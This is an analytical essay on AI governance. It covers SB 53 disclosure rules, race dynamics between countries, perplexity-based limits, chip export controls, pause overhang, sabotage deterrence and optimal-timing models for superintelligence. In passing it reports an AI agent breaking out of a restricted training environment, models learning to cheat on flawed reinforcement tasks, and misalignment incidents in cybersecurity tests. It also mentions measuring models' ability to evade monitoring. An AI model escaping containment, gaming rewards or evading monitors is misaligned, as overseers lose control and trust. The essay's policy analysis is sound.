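The Atomic Energy Commission could classify a document because it was embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell. California's SB 53 gives AI companies less freedom to withhold information in this way. Large developers must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. They may redact text to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years.

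Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours for most reports.

SB 53 does much less about the secret development that worries Kokotajlo. The public report is due only when a developer releases a model. For a model used only internally, the developer sends the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments, normally every three months. A company could therefore comply with the law while using a far stronger model than the public knew about. Requiring companies to publish the main capabilities of their internal models after a few months would close much of this gap.

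The first year has produced limited evidence. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The state's first yearly summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so the public can't yet see how many companies have filed, let alone what they left out.

Published documents have already helped in some cases. Critics could object to Fable 5's hidden limits because Anthropic had disclosed them, though it was publishing system cards long before SB 53 required anything similar. In the system card for its 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from very low to low, citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. Outsiders could see the change, even if they could not check whether the new rating was right.

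### Whistleblowers and cleared auditors

When a company leaves something out, employees may be the only people who know. SB 53 forbids retaliation against those who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer with other duties who found a problem would have to rely on more general laws. They also do not cover going to the press, which is how many Americans learned about the plutonium injections.

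Companies can also use money to keep people silent. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing. OpenAI later dropped the requirement and let former employees keep their shares. Classification would be a stronger barrier to speaking out, because an employee who revealed a government secret could go to prison.

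Auditors with security clearance can examine secret evidence and publish a conclusion without the details. Congress took this approach to nuclear weapons plants in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's experts can enter the plants and read classified documents. They cannot order changes, but they publish recommendations, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject them.

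AI evaluators are less independent. Asawa and Gonzalez complain that the companies still decide who gets access, what they may study and how much they may publish. A public body could instead assign the auditors, as researchers did for the Indian factories, and guarantee their right to publish disagreements. Each additional auditor might leak something, but most could query a model on the developer's computers without being able to copy its weights. Leicht favours building up outside evaluators quickly, so that security agencies cannot claim that only they are competent to do the work. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, have already investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

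Secrecy could also expire by default. Software researchers normally keep a newly discovered flaw secret for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. Anthropic follows this convention for the flaws its models find. Developers could withhold safety evidence while it would help an attacker, then publish it unless an independent body agreed to an extension. Model weights would need protection for longer, until models of similar ability were freely available.

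## Displaced development and conflict between states

A limit on AI binds only those who accept it or live under the law that imposes it, so it can displace dangerous work instead of ending it. If one company stops training a dangerous kind of model, customers and staff may leave for a competitor that hasn't. A strict country may lose data centres to a lenient one, and a cap on one training method gives developers a reason to spend more on another.

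Drug enforcement has often displaced production. Between 1995 and 2000, farmers in Peru and Bolivia cut the area they planted with coca by more than 60%, partly under pressure from their governments. Farmers in Colombia tripled their coca area over the same years, and United Nations surveys found that the three countries' total hardly changed.

A limit on AI development can increase the total danger even if only some of the work moves elsewhere. If it ends 100 projects at careful companies and 40 reappear at companies where each is three times as dangerous, the total danger rises by a fifth. In general, the total danger rises when the share of work that moves, multiplied by how many times as dangerous that work becomes, exceeds one. Nobody has measured either number for AI.

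Two leading companies slowed some of their own work in late 2026. OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September when an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment, according to a company statement described in Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

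Delays this short probably displace little work, but they also gain little time. Carlsmith points out that a developer that slows down alone can do so only while its lead lasts, unless it is willing to fall behind.

### Two countries and the choice to race

Carlsmith gives an example of two countries that could each build superintelligence. A country that builds it first faces a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise leads the world. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If both hold back, the eventual chance of extinction is only 10%, and neither dominates.

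He gives no values for the political outcomes, so the table below uses invented ones. Extinction counts as 0, a world led by one's own country as 100, a world led by the rival as 40, and a shared order as 70. If both countries race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| Average value to one country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 63 | 16 |
| **It races** | 50 | 33 |

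Each country does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together, but each may leave to chase a hare if he doubts that the others will stay. People more often compare AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating, whatever the other does. A stag hunt is more hopeful, because if both countries are holding back, neither has a reason to start racing. But if both are already racing, neither has a reason to stop alone, even though both would be better off if both stopped.

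With the values in the table, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same, so expectations matter a great deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese leaders who believe he means it have a reason to race, and if they do, they will confirm American fears.

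Changing one assumption at a time can remove the dilemma altogether.

| Change to the example | Best choice, whatever the rival does |
|---|---|
| Holding back together lowers the extinction risk only to 30% | Race |
| A country thinks its own victory carries a 35% risk of extinction instead of 50% | Race |
| A world led by the rival is worth 10, and a shared order 55 | Race |
| The extinction risk is 80% if both countries race | Hold back |

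In the second row, a government prefers to race even though it believes that winning has a one in three chance of killing everyone. The last row could apply if the two projects might fail separately, so that a country joining the race adds a second source of disaster to its rival's.

The exact thresholds depend on the invented values. Carlsmith also warns that real governments may misjudge the risks or act irrationally.

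### Limits based on perplexity

Companies face a similar choice, and OpenAI has proposed a way for them to make it together. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on a measure called perplexity. He suggested that developers use perplexity and other measurements to set common limits, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. As Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

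Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, they reward the model for completing tasks such as solving problems or writing code.

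A limit on compute loosens as methods improve. A limit based on perplexity has the clear advantage of accounting for better pretraining methods, which lower perplexity just as more chips do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR's staff who prefers perplexity to compute for roughly this reason. But he adds that developers prepare text and choose data differently, which makes scores hard to compare across companies.

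Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own record, but described three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models had almost the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

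A company could also make its model's score worse on purpose. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, but it could still be very capable. Ivanov gives this deliberately silly example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and suspects that subtler tricks exist. Kaplan thinks such evasion would cost a company almost nothing.

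His third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. A model that learns to predict text mostly imitates people, whereas one that learns from rewards may learn to cheat if a task has a flaw. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

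Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He examined 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a broad capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. A cap would then at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, or to a world in which companies had no other way to improve. In such a world they would probably push reinforcement learning harder, and the cap would slow them less.

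OpenAI's history also suggests that a cap on pretraining could fail to slow much of AI progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had similar pretraining scores, according to Mowshowitz. A cap at GPT-4's score would have done little to slow most of the progress between them.

The substitution would make AI more dangerous only if Kaplan's extra risk is large enough to outweigh the slower growth in capability. If a cap halved the yearly gain in capability, and all of the remaining gain came from reinforcement learning, the yearly risk would rise only if that gain were more than twice as dangerous as the same gain is on average today. Kaplan's evidence shows that faulty training tasks can do harm, but not that the difference is this large. Slower growth would also give researchers more time to work on safety.

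Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit that used several such measures would be harder to avoid by switching methods. Pachocki also wanted other measurements, so the two disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity.

Laws can have the same weakness. In the January 2025 working paper *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo observed that governments were basing rules on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs produce better models, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when people use them. The American state laws partly address this by counting compute from later training as well as pretraining, but they do not count the compute a model uses to answer a question.

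### Did chip controls slow China?

American export controls on chips are the best available test of whether one country can hold back another's AI. The controls plausibly leave Chinese developers with fewer good chips, but also give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

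Domestic chips have not filled the gap. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. But in December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that all of Huawei's AI chips would supply only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, down from 5% in 2025, because Nvidia's output was growing faster.

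Critics of the controls can point to DeepSeek's V3 model, which impressed American researchers at the end of 2024. DeepSeek trained it on about 2,000 Nvidia chips designed to comply with the first version of the rules. Scarcity therefore did not prevent Chinese companies from building strong models, and it may have encouraged them to find more efficient methods. V3 is weaker evidence that the later rules failed, because the United States did not ban sales of that chip to China until October 2023. Smuggling also makes the effect of the controls harder to judge. The Center for a New American Security, an American research organisation, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

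Ivanov's figures provide a rough check on the overall result. The best models with public weights, most of which are Chinese, improved by 13.3 points a year, compared with a trend of 16.6 for all leading models. This fits the view that China kept advancing but more slowly than the United States. The figures can't show how much of the difference came from chips, because money, talent and data also affect progress.

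China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the controls. It set up a national investment fund to do so in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018. But the controls made the effort more urgent and guaranteed it a market. The Chinese government now protects that market itself. In January 2026, after Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the chip was not permitted. Loosening the controls may therefore do less to stop substitution than the critics hope, which is consistent with Tang and Tran's finding about the H200.

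American export controls on chips have probably slowed Chinese AI somewhat and sped up China's development of its own chips. The slowdown helps reduce the risk of misalignment if American companies use some of their longer lead to work on safety. China's own chips could become a serious problem later, because an agreement that relied on counting Western chips would cover less of China's computing power. The controls may also have convinced Chinese leaders that the United States is racing to develop AI, which would make it harder for both sides to hold back.

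### Giving up a lead

Amodei supports export controls partly because he fears what would happen if democracies fell behind. In his September essay he writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." An authoritarian government with much better AI could break into other countries' computer systems, build better weapons and watch its own citizens more closely. If its lead became large enough, nobody might be able to remove that government from power.

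Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination, when factories, energy supplies and alliances also decide wars. If AI became powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

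These are good questions about a lead of a few months at today's pace of AI progress. They have less force if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because a few months could then mean a very large difference in capability. The danger of losing control would also grow in that case.

Suppose the United States can either race, with an even chance of winning, or stop first and hope that China follows. On Carlsmith's numbers, racing carries a 55% risk of extinction, and stopping first carries a lower risk if the chance that China follows is more than 10%. If the comparison also includes the value of the political outcomes, that chance has to exceed 36% for stopping first to be better. Most of the case against stopping first therefore depends on how bad a world led by China would be, rather than on the risk of extinction. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing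 to superintelligence, but it might be tempted to if the United States gave up its lead.

### Progress stored up during a pause

A pause can also create danger when it ends. Companies may keep buying chips to serve their customers during the pause, and researchers may keep improving their methods in small experiments. When the pause ends, developers can use the additional chips and improved methods all at once.

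If the number of chips doubled each year and the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, then after a two-year pause developers could train with 32 times as much effective computing power as before, because they would have four times as many chips and use them eight times as efficiently. If efficiency instead rose sixfold each year, the factor would be 144. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same point in smaller steps, and people could have studied each model's failures before anyone trained the next one. Carlsmith worries that built-up progress could harm a society that has had no chance to adapt to it.

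Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing them, without a treaty or inspections. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, more than in any earlier year. One was the largest human-made explosion in history. The moratorium still spared people nearly three years of fallout from the three countries' tests, and in 1963 they signed a treaty that ended their tests above ground.

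Under a cap on perplexity, developers would spend years improving reinforcement learning. When the cap was relaxed, they could apply what they had learned to a much better pretrained model, and its capability might jump further than either improvement alone would suggest.

Supporters of a pause can reply that fewer companies would buy chips if they could not use them for larger training runs, and that research would slow too. Governments could also lift a pause in stages. If they allowed a fourfold increase in effective compute at first and another every six months, developers would need a year to use up a 32-fold backlog. Evaluators could test the models at each stage. A staged approach would work only if the pause ended as planned. If it collapsed because one country cheated, the others would hurry to catch up.

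### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rather threaten a rival's AI project than trust the rival to hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version of this strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that if one state came close to superintelligence, it would either dominate the others or lose control of the system. Both outcomes would threaten its rivals, who would therefore have a strong reason to stop it. A state that expected to be stopped might not try to build superintelligence.

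The three authors describe a ladder of escalation that begins with spying and secret interference in training runs, moves up to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and ends with bombing. They want governments to make the ladder clear to one another and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They think states already have these options, and that planning for them would make an unavoidable situation more stable.

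Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but a state that wants to prevent superintelligence has to act before a rival finishes building it, on evidence that may be wrong. Peter Wildeford questions whether states could see a rival's progress clearly enough and whether sabotage would reliably stop it, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information.

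Imperfect information can lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose one foreign project in 20 is dangerous, and a spy agency raises the alarm for 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit about two harmless projects for each dangerous one.

Past attacks on nuclear facilities had mixed results. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. But *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Saddam Hussein responded to Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor by secretly starting a more determined weapons programme. That attack displaced the work to places that were harder to monitor. An AI project might be easier to move than a reactor, because its developers can copy the model's weights to another country before an attack.

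A threat to stop a rival's project could lead to war by the following steps:

1. A government warns that it will sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Its rival hides its most advanced work or moves it underground.
2. The first government now sees less of the project. It begins to rely on indirect signs, such as chip purchases and electricity use.
3. One of these signs suggests that the rival is close. If the government waits for better evidence, it may lose its last chance to act.
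4. It attacks the power supply of a data centre. The rival cannot tell whether this is a limited attack or the start of a larger one, especially if its armed forces use the same data centre.
5. The rival strikes back at data centres or military bases, and each side begins to fear that it will lose its nuclear weapons unless it uses them.

Rendall and colleagues explain why AI could make several of these steps more likely. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A state weakened by a secret cyberattack might not know it, and might enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided. A government might also fear that its rival's AI could find its submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, but even a mistaken fear could make leaders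 quicker to strike in a crisis. Leaders would also have less time to think if armies had automated much of their work.

The three researchers describe three risks of an AI race in general: a rival could win, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Many of these dangers would exist even without threats of sabotage. Sabotage addresses the risks of a rival winning and of people losing control, but it adds to the risk of war.

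A war could then bring back the danger it was meant to remove. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) points out that countries have usually built nuclear weapons because of wars or hostile neighbours. War increases public funding, makes countries more willing to take risks and creates distrust that makes cooperation difficult. Two countries that had just bombed each other's data centres would probably rebuild them under military control and spend less time on safety tests.

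People who care mainly about extinction may still find the threat worthwhile. The essay cites a 2008 survey in which the median respondent gave nuclear war a 10% chance of killing more than a billion people but only a 1% chance of causing extinction. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from misaligned AI much higher might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Leaders who thought this way would make more credible threats and would be more likely to carry them out after a false alarm.

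### What verified agreements could change

If inspectors reported on a rival's data centres, a government would have less need to guess. If inspections in the earlier spy agency example cut false alarms from 10% of harmless projects to 1%, about 83% of alarms would be correct, instead of a third. A government that still had doubts could ask for another inspection before considering an attack.

Inspections can also help two countries hold back AI development in the first place, because they make each country more confident that the other is doing the same. They don't have to be perfect. If a secret project takes a year and inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering it each month, they will find it before it finishes about 72% of the time. If the agreed limit is low enough that cheating takes two years, that rises to 92%. A lower limit therefore makes cheating less attractive, though it also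 prevents more useful work.

A limit on AI capability would be harder to verify than the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their medium-range missiles. American and Soviet inspectors could count the 2,692 missiles and watch them being cut up or burned. Inspectors checking a limit on AI capability would need access to the models and honest tests of them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might itself help to monitor agreements, but both sides would first have to trust the AI that did the monitoring.

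OpenAI's leaders have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Such a body could set the same limits for companies in different countries, so that careful companies would lose less ground to competitors. It could also manage the end of a pause, so that no country had to wonder whether others would resume development first.

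An agreement between the United States and China alone would leave out other countries that might welcome the displaced data centres. The two could sell advanced chips only to countries that accepted the same inspections. This would work as long as nobody else could make enough good chips.

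## The costs of delay

Even a pause that every country observed would have drawbacks. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. If safe advanced AI could also lower the risk of catastrophes unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war, a delay would leave everyone exposed to the higher risk for longer.

### Lost lives and lost services

Both of these losses are side effects of a pause, since even a pause that cost nothing to run would cause them. Lost services are closer to an opportunity cost. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and the development of better models. In one version, the laboratory does only safety research for seven and a half months before it resumes development. Its customers lose about 4% of the value of five years of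 AI services because the chips are used for that research instead.

The line is hard to draw because some of those customers may be hospitals, and because lost income can itself cause deaths. A pause also differs from most regulations because the cure it withholds hasn't been invented and might not have worked. A ban on asbestos brakes, by contrast, removes a product that drivers already use. An analyst who can't decide which label fits a loss should at least count it only once.

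### Bostrom's timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and mostly measures them in years of life. In his model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, new medicine gives everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 1,400 more years of life on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once.

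If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching now gives people more years of life on average unless the chance of failure is above about 97%. At that point, the remaining 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, about as many as they would have without launching.

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the chance of failure by a fixed proportion each year. The average number of years people can expect if the launch happens *t* years from now is then:

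E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). p₀ is the starting risk of failure, and *r* is how fast it falls. The first term is the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

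If P is the AI risk at a given moment, waiting longer is worthwhile as long as rP is greater than m₀(1 − P) − m₁. The left side is the rate at which the risk is falling. The right side is the rate at which people die during the wait (m₀), reduced because some of them would have died in a failed launch anyway and a few people would still die after a successful one (m₁).

The model gives these waiting times:

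| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

How long it is worth waiting usually depends more on how fast the risk falls than on where it starts. If research halves the risk every year, a starting risk of 80% justifies only two more years of waiting than a starting risk of 20%, because the risk falls from 80% to 20% in two years. The wait is shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The starting level still has some effect, since cutting the risk by a tenth removes eight percentage points from a risk of 80% but only half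 a point from a risk of 5%.

If the risk doesn't fall, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even when the chance of killing everyone is 95%. A 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years, which is more than 40. This result depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the best choice is never to launch when the risk stays at 50% or more.

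### The break-even rate

Carlsmith uses a simpler version of the same reasoning. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion, die each year. To a first approximation, assuming safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay is worth it for people alive today if it lowers the risk of a misalignment catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points.

He makes a similar calculation for humanity as a whole. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year, so a delay helps humanity survive if each year of it lowers misalignment risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

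The table shows how long a delay would remain worthwhile under this simple rule if safety research cut the remaining risk by a tenth each year.

| Starting risk | At Bostrom's 2.5% | At 0.75% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 16 years |
| 20% | No delay | 10 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 19 years | 38 years |

The rule gives slightly shorter delays than Bostrom's formula because it leaves out the chance that people who die during the wait would have died in a failed launch. It also implies that people should eventually launch while some risk remains. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, further delay is no longer worthwhile once the risk reaches 25% at Bostrom's death rate, 7.5% at an annual death rate of 0.75%, or 1% at a rate of 0.1%.

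Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high, and the evidence supports him for delays of a few years. At that rate, about 200 million people would die next year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. He got 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but most people face a low risk of death for decades and a much higher one in old age. Using 0.75% in Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Over several decades, 0.75% would be too low because the people alive today will grow old.

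The 0.1% figure has much weaker support than death statistics do, because there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate it. It corresponds to a 10% risk over a century, which Carlsmith rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%.

Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk either. Gan uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development goes at full speed and about 40% under a strict safety regime, which Gan treats as a one-year pause. The implied fall of 35 percentage points in a year is nearly 50 times what the 0.75% rule requires.

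Many people put the starting risk much lower, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put it at 5% to 10%. In the same model, a year's pause would lower a 5% risk by about 3 percentage points, which is still enough to justify the delay. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the pause would lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. It would then be worthwhile for humanity's survival but would harm people alive today more than it helped them.

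### Would advanced AI save so many lives?

These break-even rates assume that safe superintelligence would end nearly all deaths from disease and ageing, or nearly all other existential risk. Smaller gains would reduce the loss from waiting. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, Bostrom's model would favour never launching over launching immediately at any risk above a third. With the same gain, and a risk that started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, his formula would recommend waiting about 20 years instead of 9.

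A commenter on the essay *The costs of caution*, who had thought about the question while a spouse was dying, still favoured caution because the risks seemed too great. Another commenter expected AI to speed up medical research greatly, but pointed out that a shortage of researchers is often not the main constraint. For example, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, after trials.

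Slow clinical trials are a weaker argument for delaying superintelligence than they seem, because if a treatment reaches patients ten years after superintelligence, postponing superintelligence by a year still postpones the treatment by a year. Delay would do much less harm only if the treatments saved fewer people or doctors could find them without superintelligence.

### Who bears the cost

Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries lose almost nothing by waiting a year, because their risk of dying in that year is already about as low as Bostrom expects it to be after a successful launch. An 85-year-old has roughly a one in ten chance of dying during that year. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people therefore have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay.

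Future generations have the opposite interest, since a failed launch would prevent them from existing. Suppose this makes extinction ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today. A year's delay then does 0.75 points of harm through ordinary deaths, plus ten times 0.1 points through other causes of extinction, for a total of 1.75. Each point off the misalignment risk prevents ten points of harm, so delay breaks even if it lowers that risk by 0.175 points a year. If extinction is a hundred times as bad, the break-even rate is about 0.11. It never falls below 0.1, because each year of waiting carries a 0.1-point risk of extinction from other causes.

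Bostrom deliberately left future people out of his analysis, and he acknowledges his own 2003 finding that counting them can make very long delays the best choice. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom considers Bostrom's policy recommendations reckless and thinks this stated limit lets Bostrom disown them if anyone objects. Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. At the very least, he wants a solid majority of the world's people to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

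In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole truth, and that he was working out what follows from one part of a reasonable ethical view. He added that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. His critics rightly answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out. Many people alive today want their grandchildren to have descendants, so even a model that counts only present people's interests is incomplete if it leaves out this wish.

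### Danger during a pause

The background risk may not stay constant. Carlsmith thinks the danger of a biological catastrophe may be rising as AI makes the necessary skills available to more people, and a pause in training new models would not remove the ones already in use. If other existential risks rose to 0.5% a year, a delay that started with a 20% misalignment risk would remain worthwhile for 14 years instead of 29.

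Background risk counts against waiting only to the extent that superintelligence would remove it. Carlsmith thinks the years after its creation could still be dangerous, and superintelligence might bring new threats. If it only halved the other risks, the break-even rate for humanity would also halve.

A rising background risk can also affect when a pause should begin. Bostrom would move quickly until AGI is possible, then pause just before its full release, because researchers could then study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months after AGI becomes possible, then by 25% a year for a year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. An initial risk of 50% would drop to about 26% in the first 1.3 years, and launching would then be optimal in his model.

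Waiting another year would lower that risk by a further 1.3 points, which is less than 2.5 but more than 0.75. With the lower death rate, the simple rule would therefore extend the pause to about six years. Carlsmith mentions that waiting may be more dangerous when AGI is nearly finished, which is a reason to begin earlier.

A pause could also last too long. Carlsmith warns against refusing to resume until someone has formally proved that AI is safe, since the last small reductions in risk may not be worth the time they take. Bostrom fears that whoever is in charge would always be healthy enough to prefer to wait a few more years, which would make a temporary pause permanent.

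### Benefits from weaker AI

Delay would do less harm if weaker AI could provide much of the benefit in the meantime. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Kokotajlo described a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development and pause in the mid-2030s, at AI that matches the best human experts but works faster and more cheaply. The economy would still roughly double each year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans would have jobs, with a public dividend supporting the rest. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

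If AI at that level cut the yearly death rate from 0.75% to 0.5%, superintelligence would have fewer deaths left to prevent, and the break-even rate for people alive today would fall to 0.5 points. Bostrom doubts that weaker AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and take years to reach most of the world. But he accepted in the online discussion that weaker AI might speed up research on ageing, which he considers another reason to pause late.

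AI that can do the work of the best experts may also be the kind that people wanted to delay. In Gan's main scenario, the 75% risk of catastrophe comes entirely from the 18 months in which AI advances to that level. The AI Futures Project's plan would still reach that level, but over many years, with more time for safety research.

Carlsmith discusses Anthony Aguirre's more cautious proposal to build only "tool AI", which would not combine general ability, independence and great skill in one system. He expects such tools to provide less benefit than their supporters hope. A pause could still exempt systems that only do work such as designing drugs, if regulators could tell them apart from general ones. Governments could also use the pause to speed up clinical trials, which would bring new medicines to patients sooner whether people or AI had designed them.

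## Side effects of making AI systems obedient

Researchers could use the time gained by a pause to make AI systems follow instructions more reliably. If they succeeded, people would be less likely to lose control of AI, but whoever gave the instructions would have a workforce that rarely refused them.

### People who can refuse

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and told the KGB's elite Alpha unit to prepare an attack on the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusals do not always stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters, but other officers carried out the order, and a military court sent him to prison.

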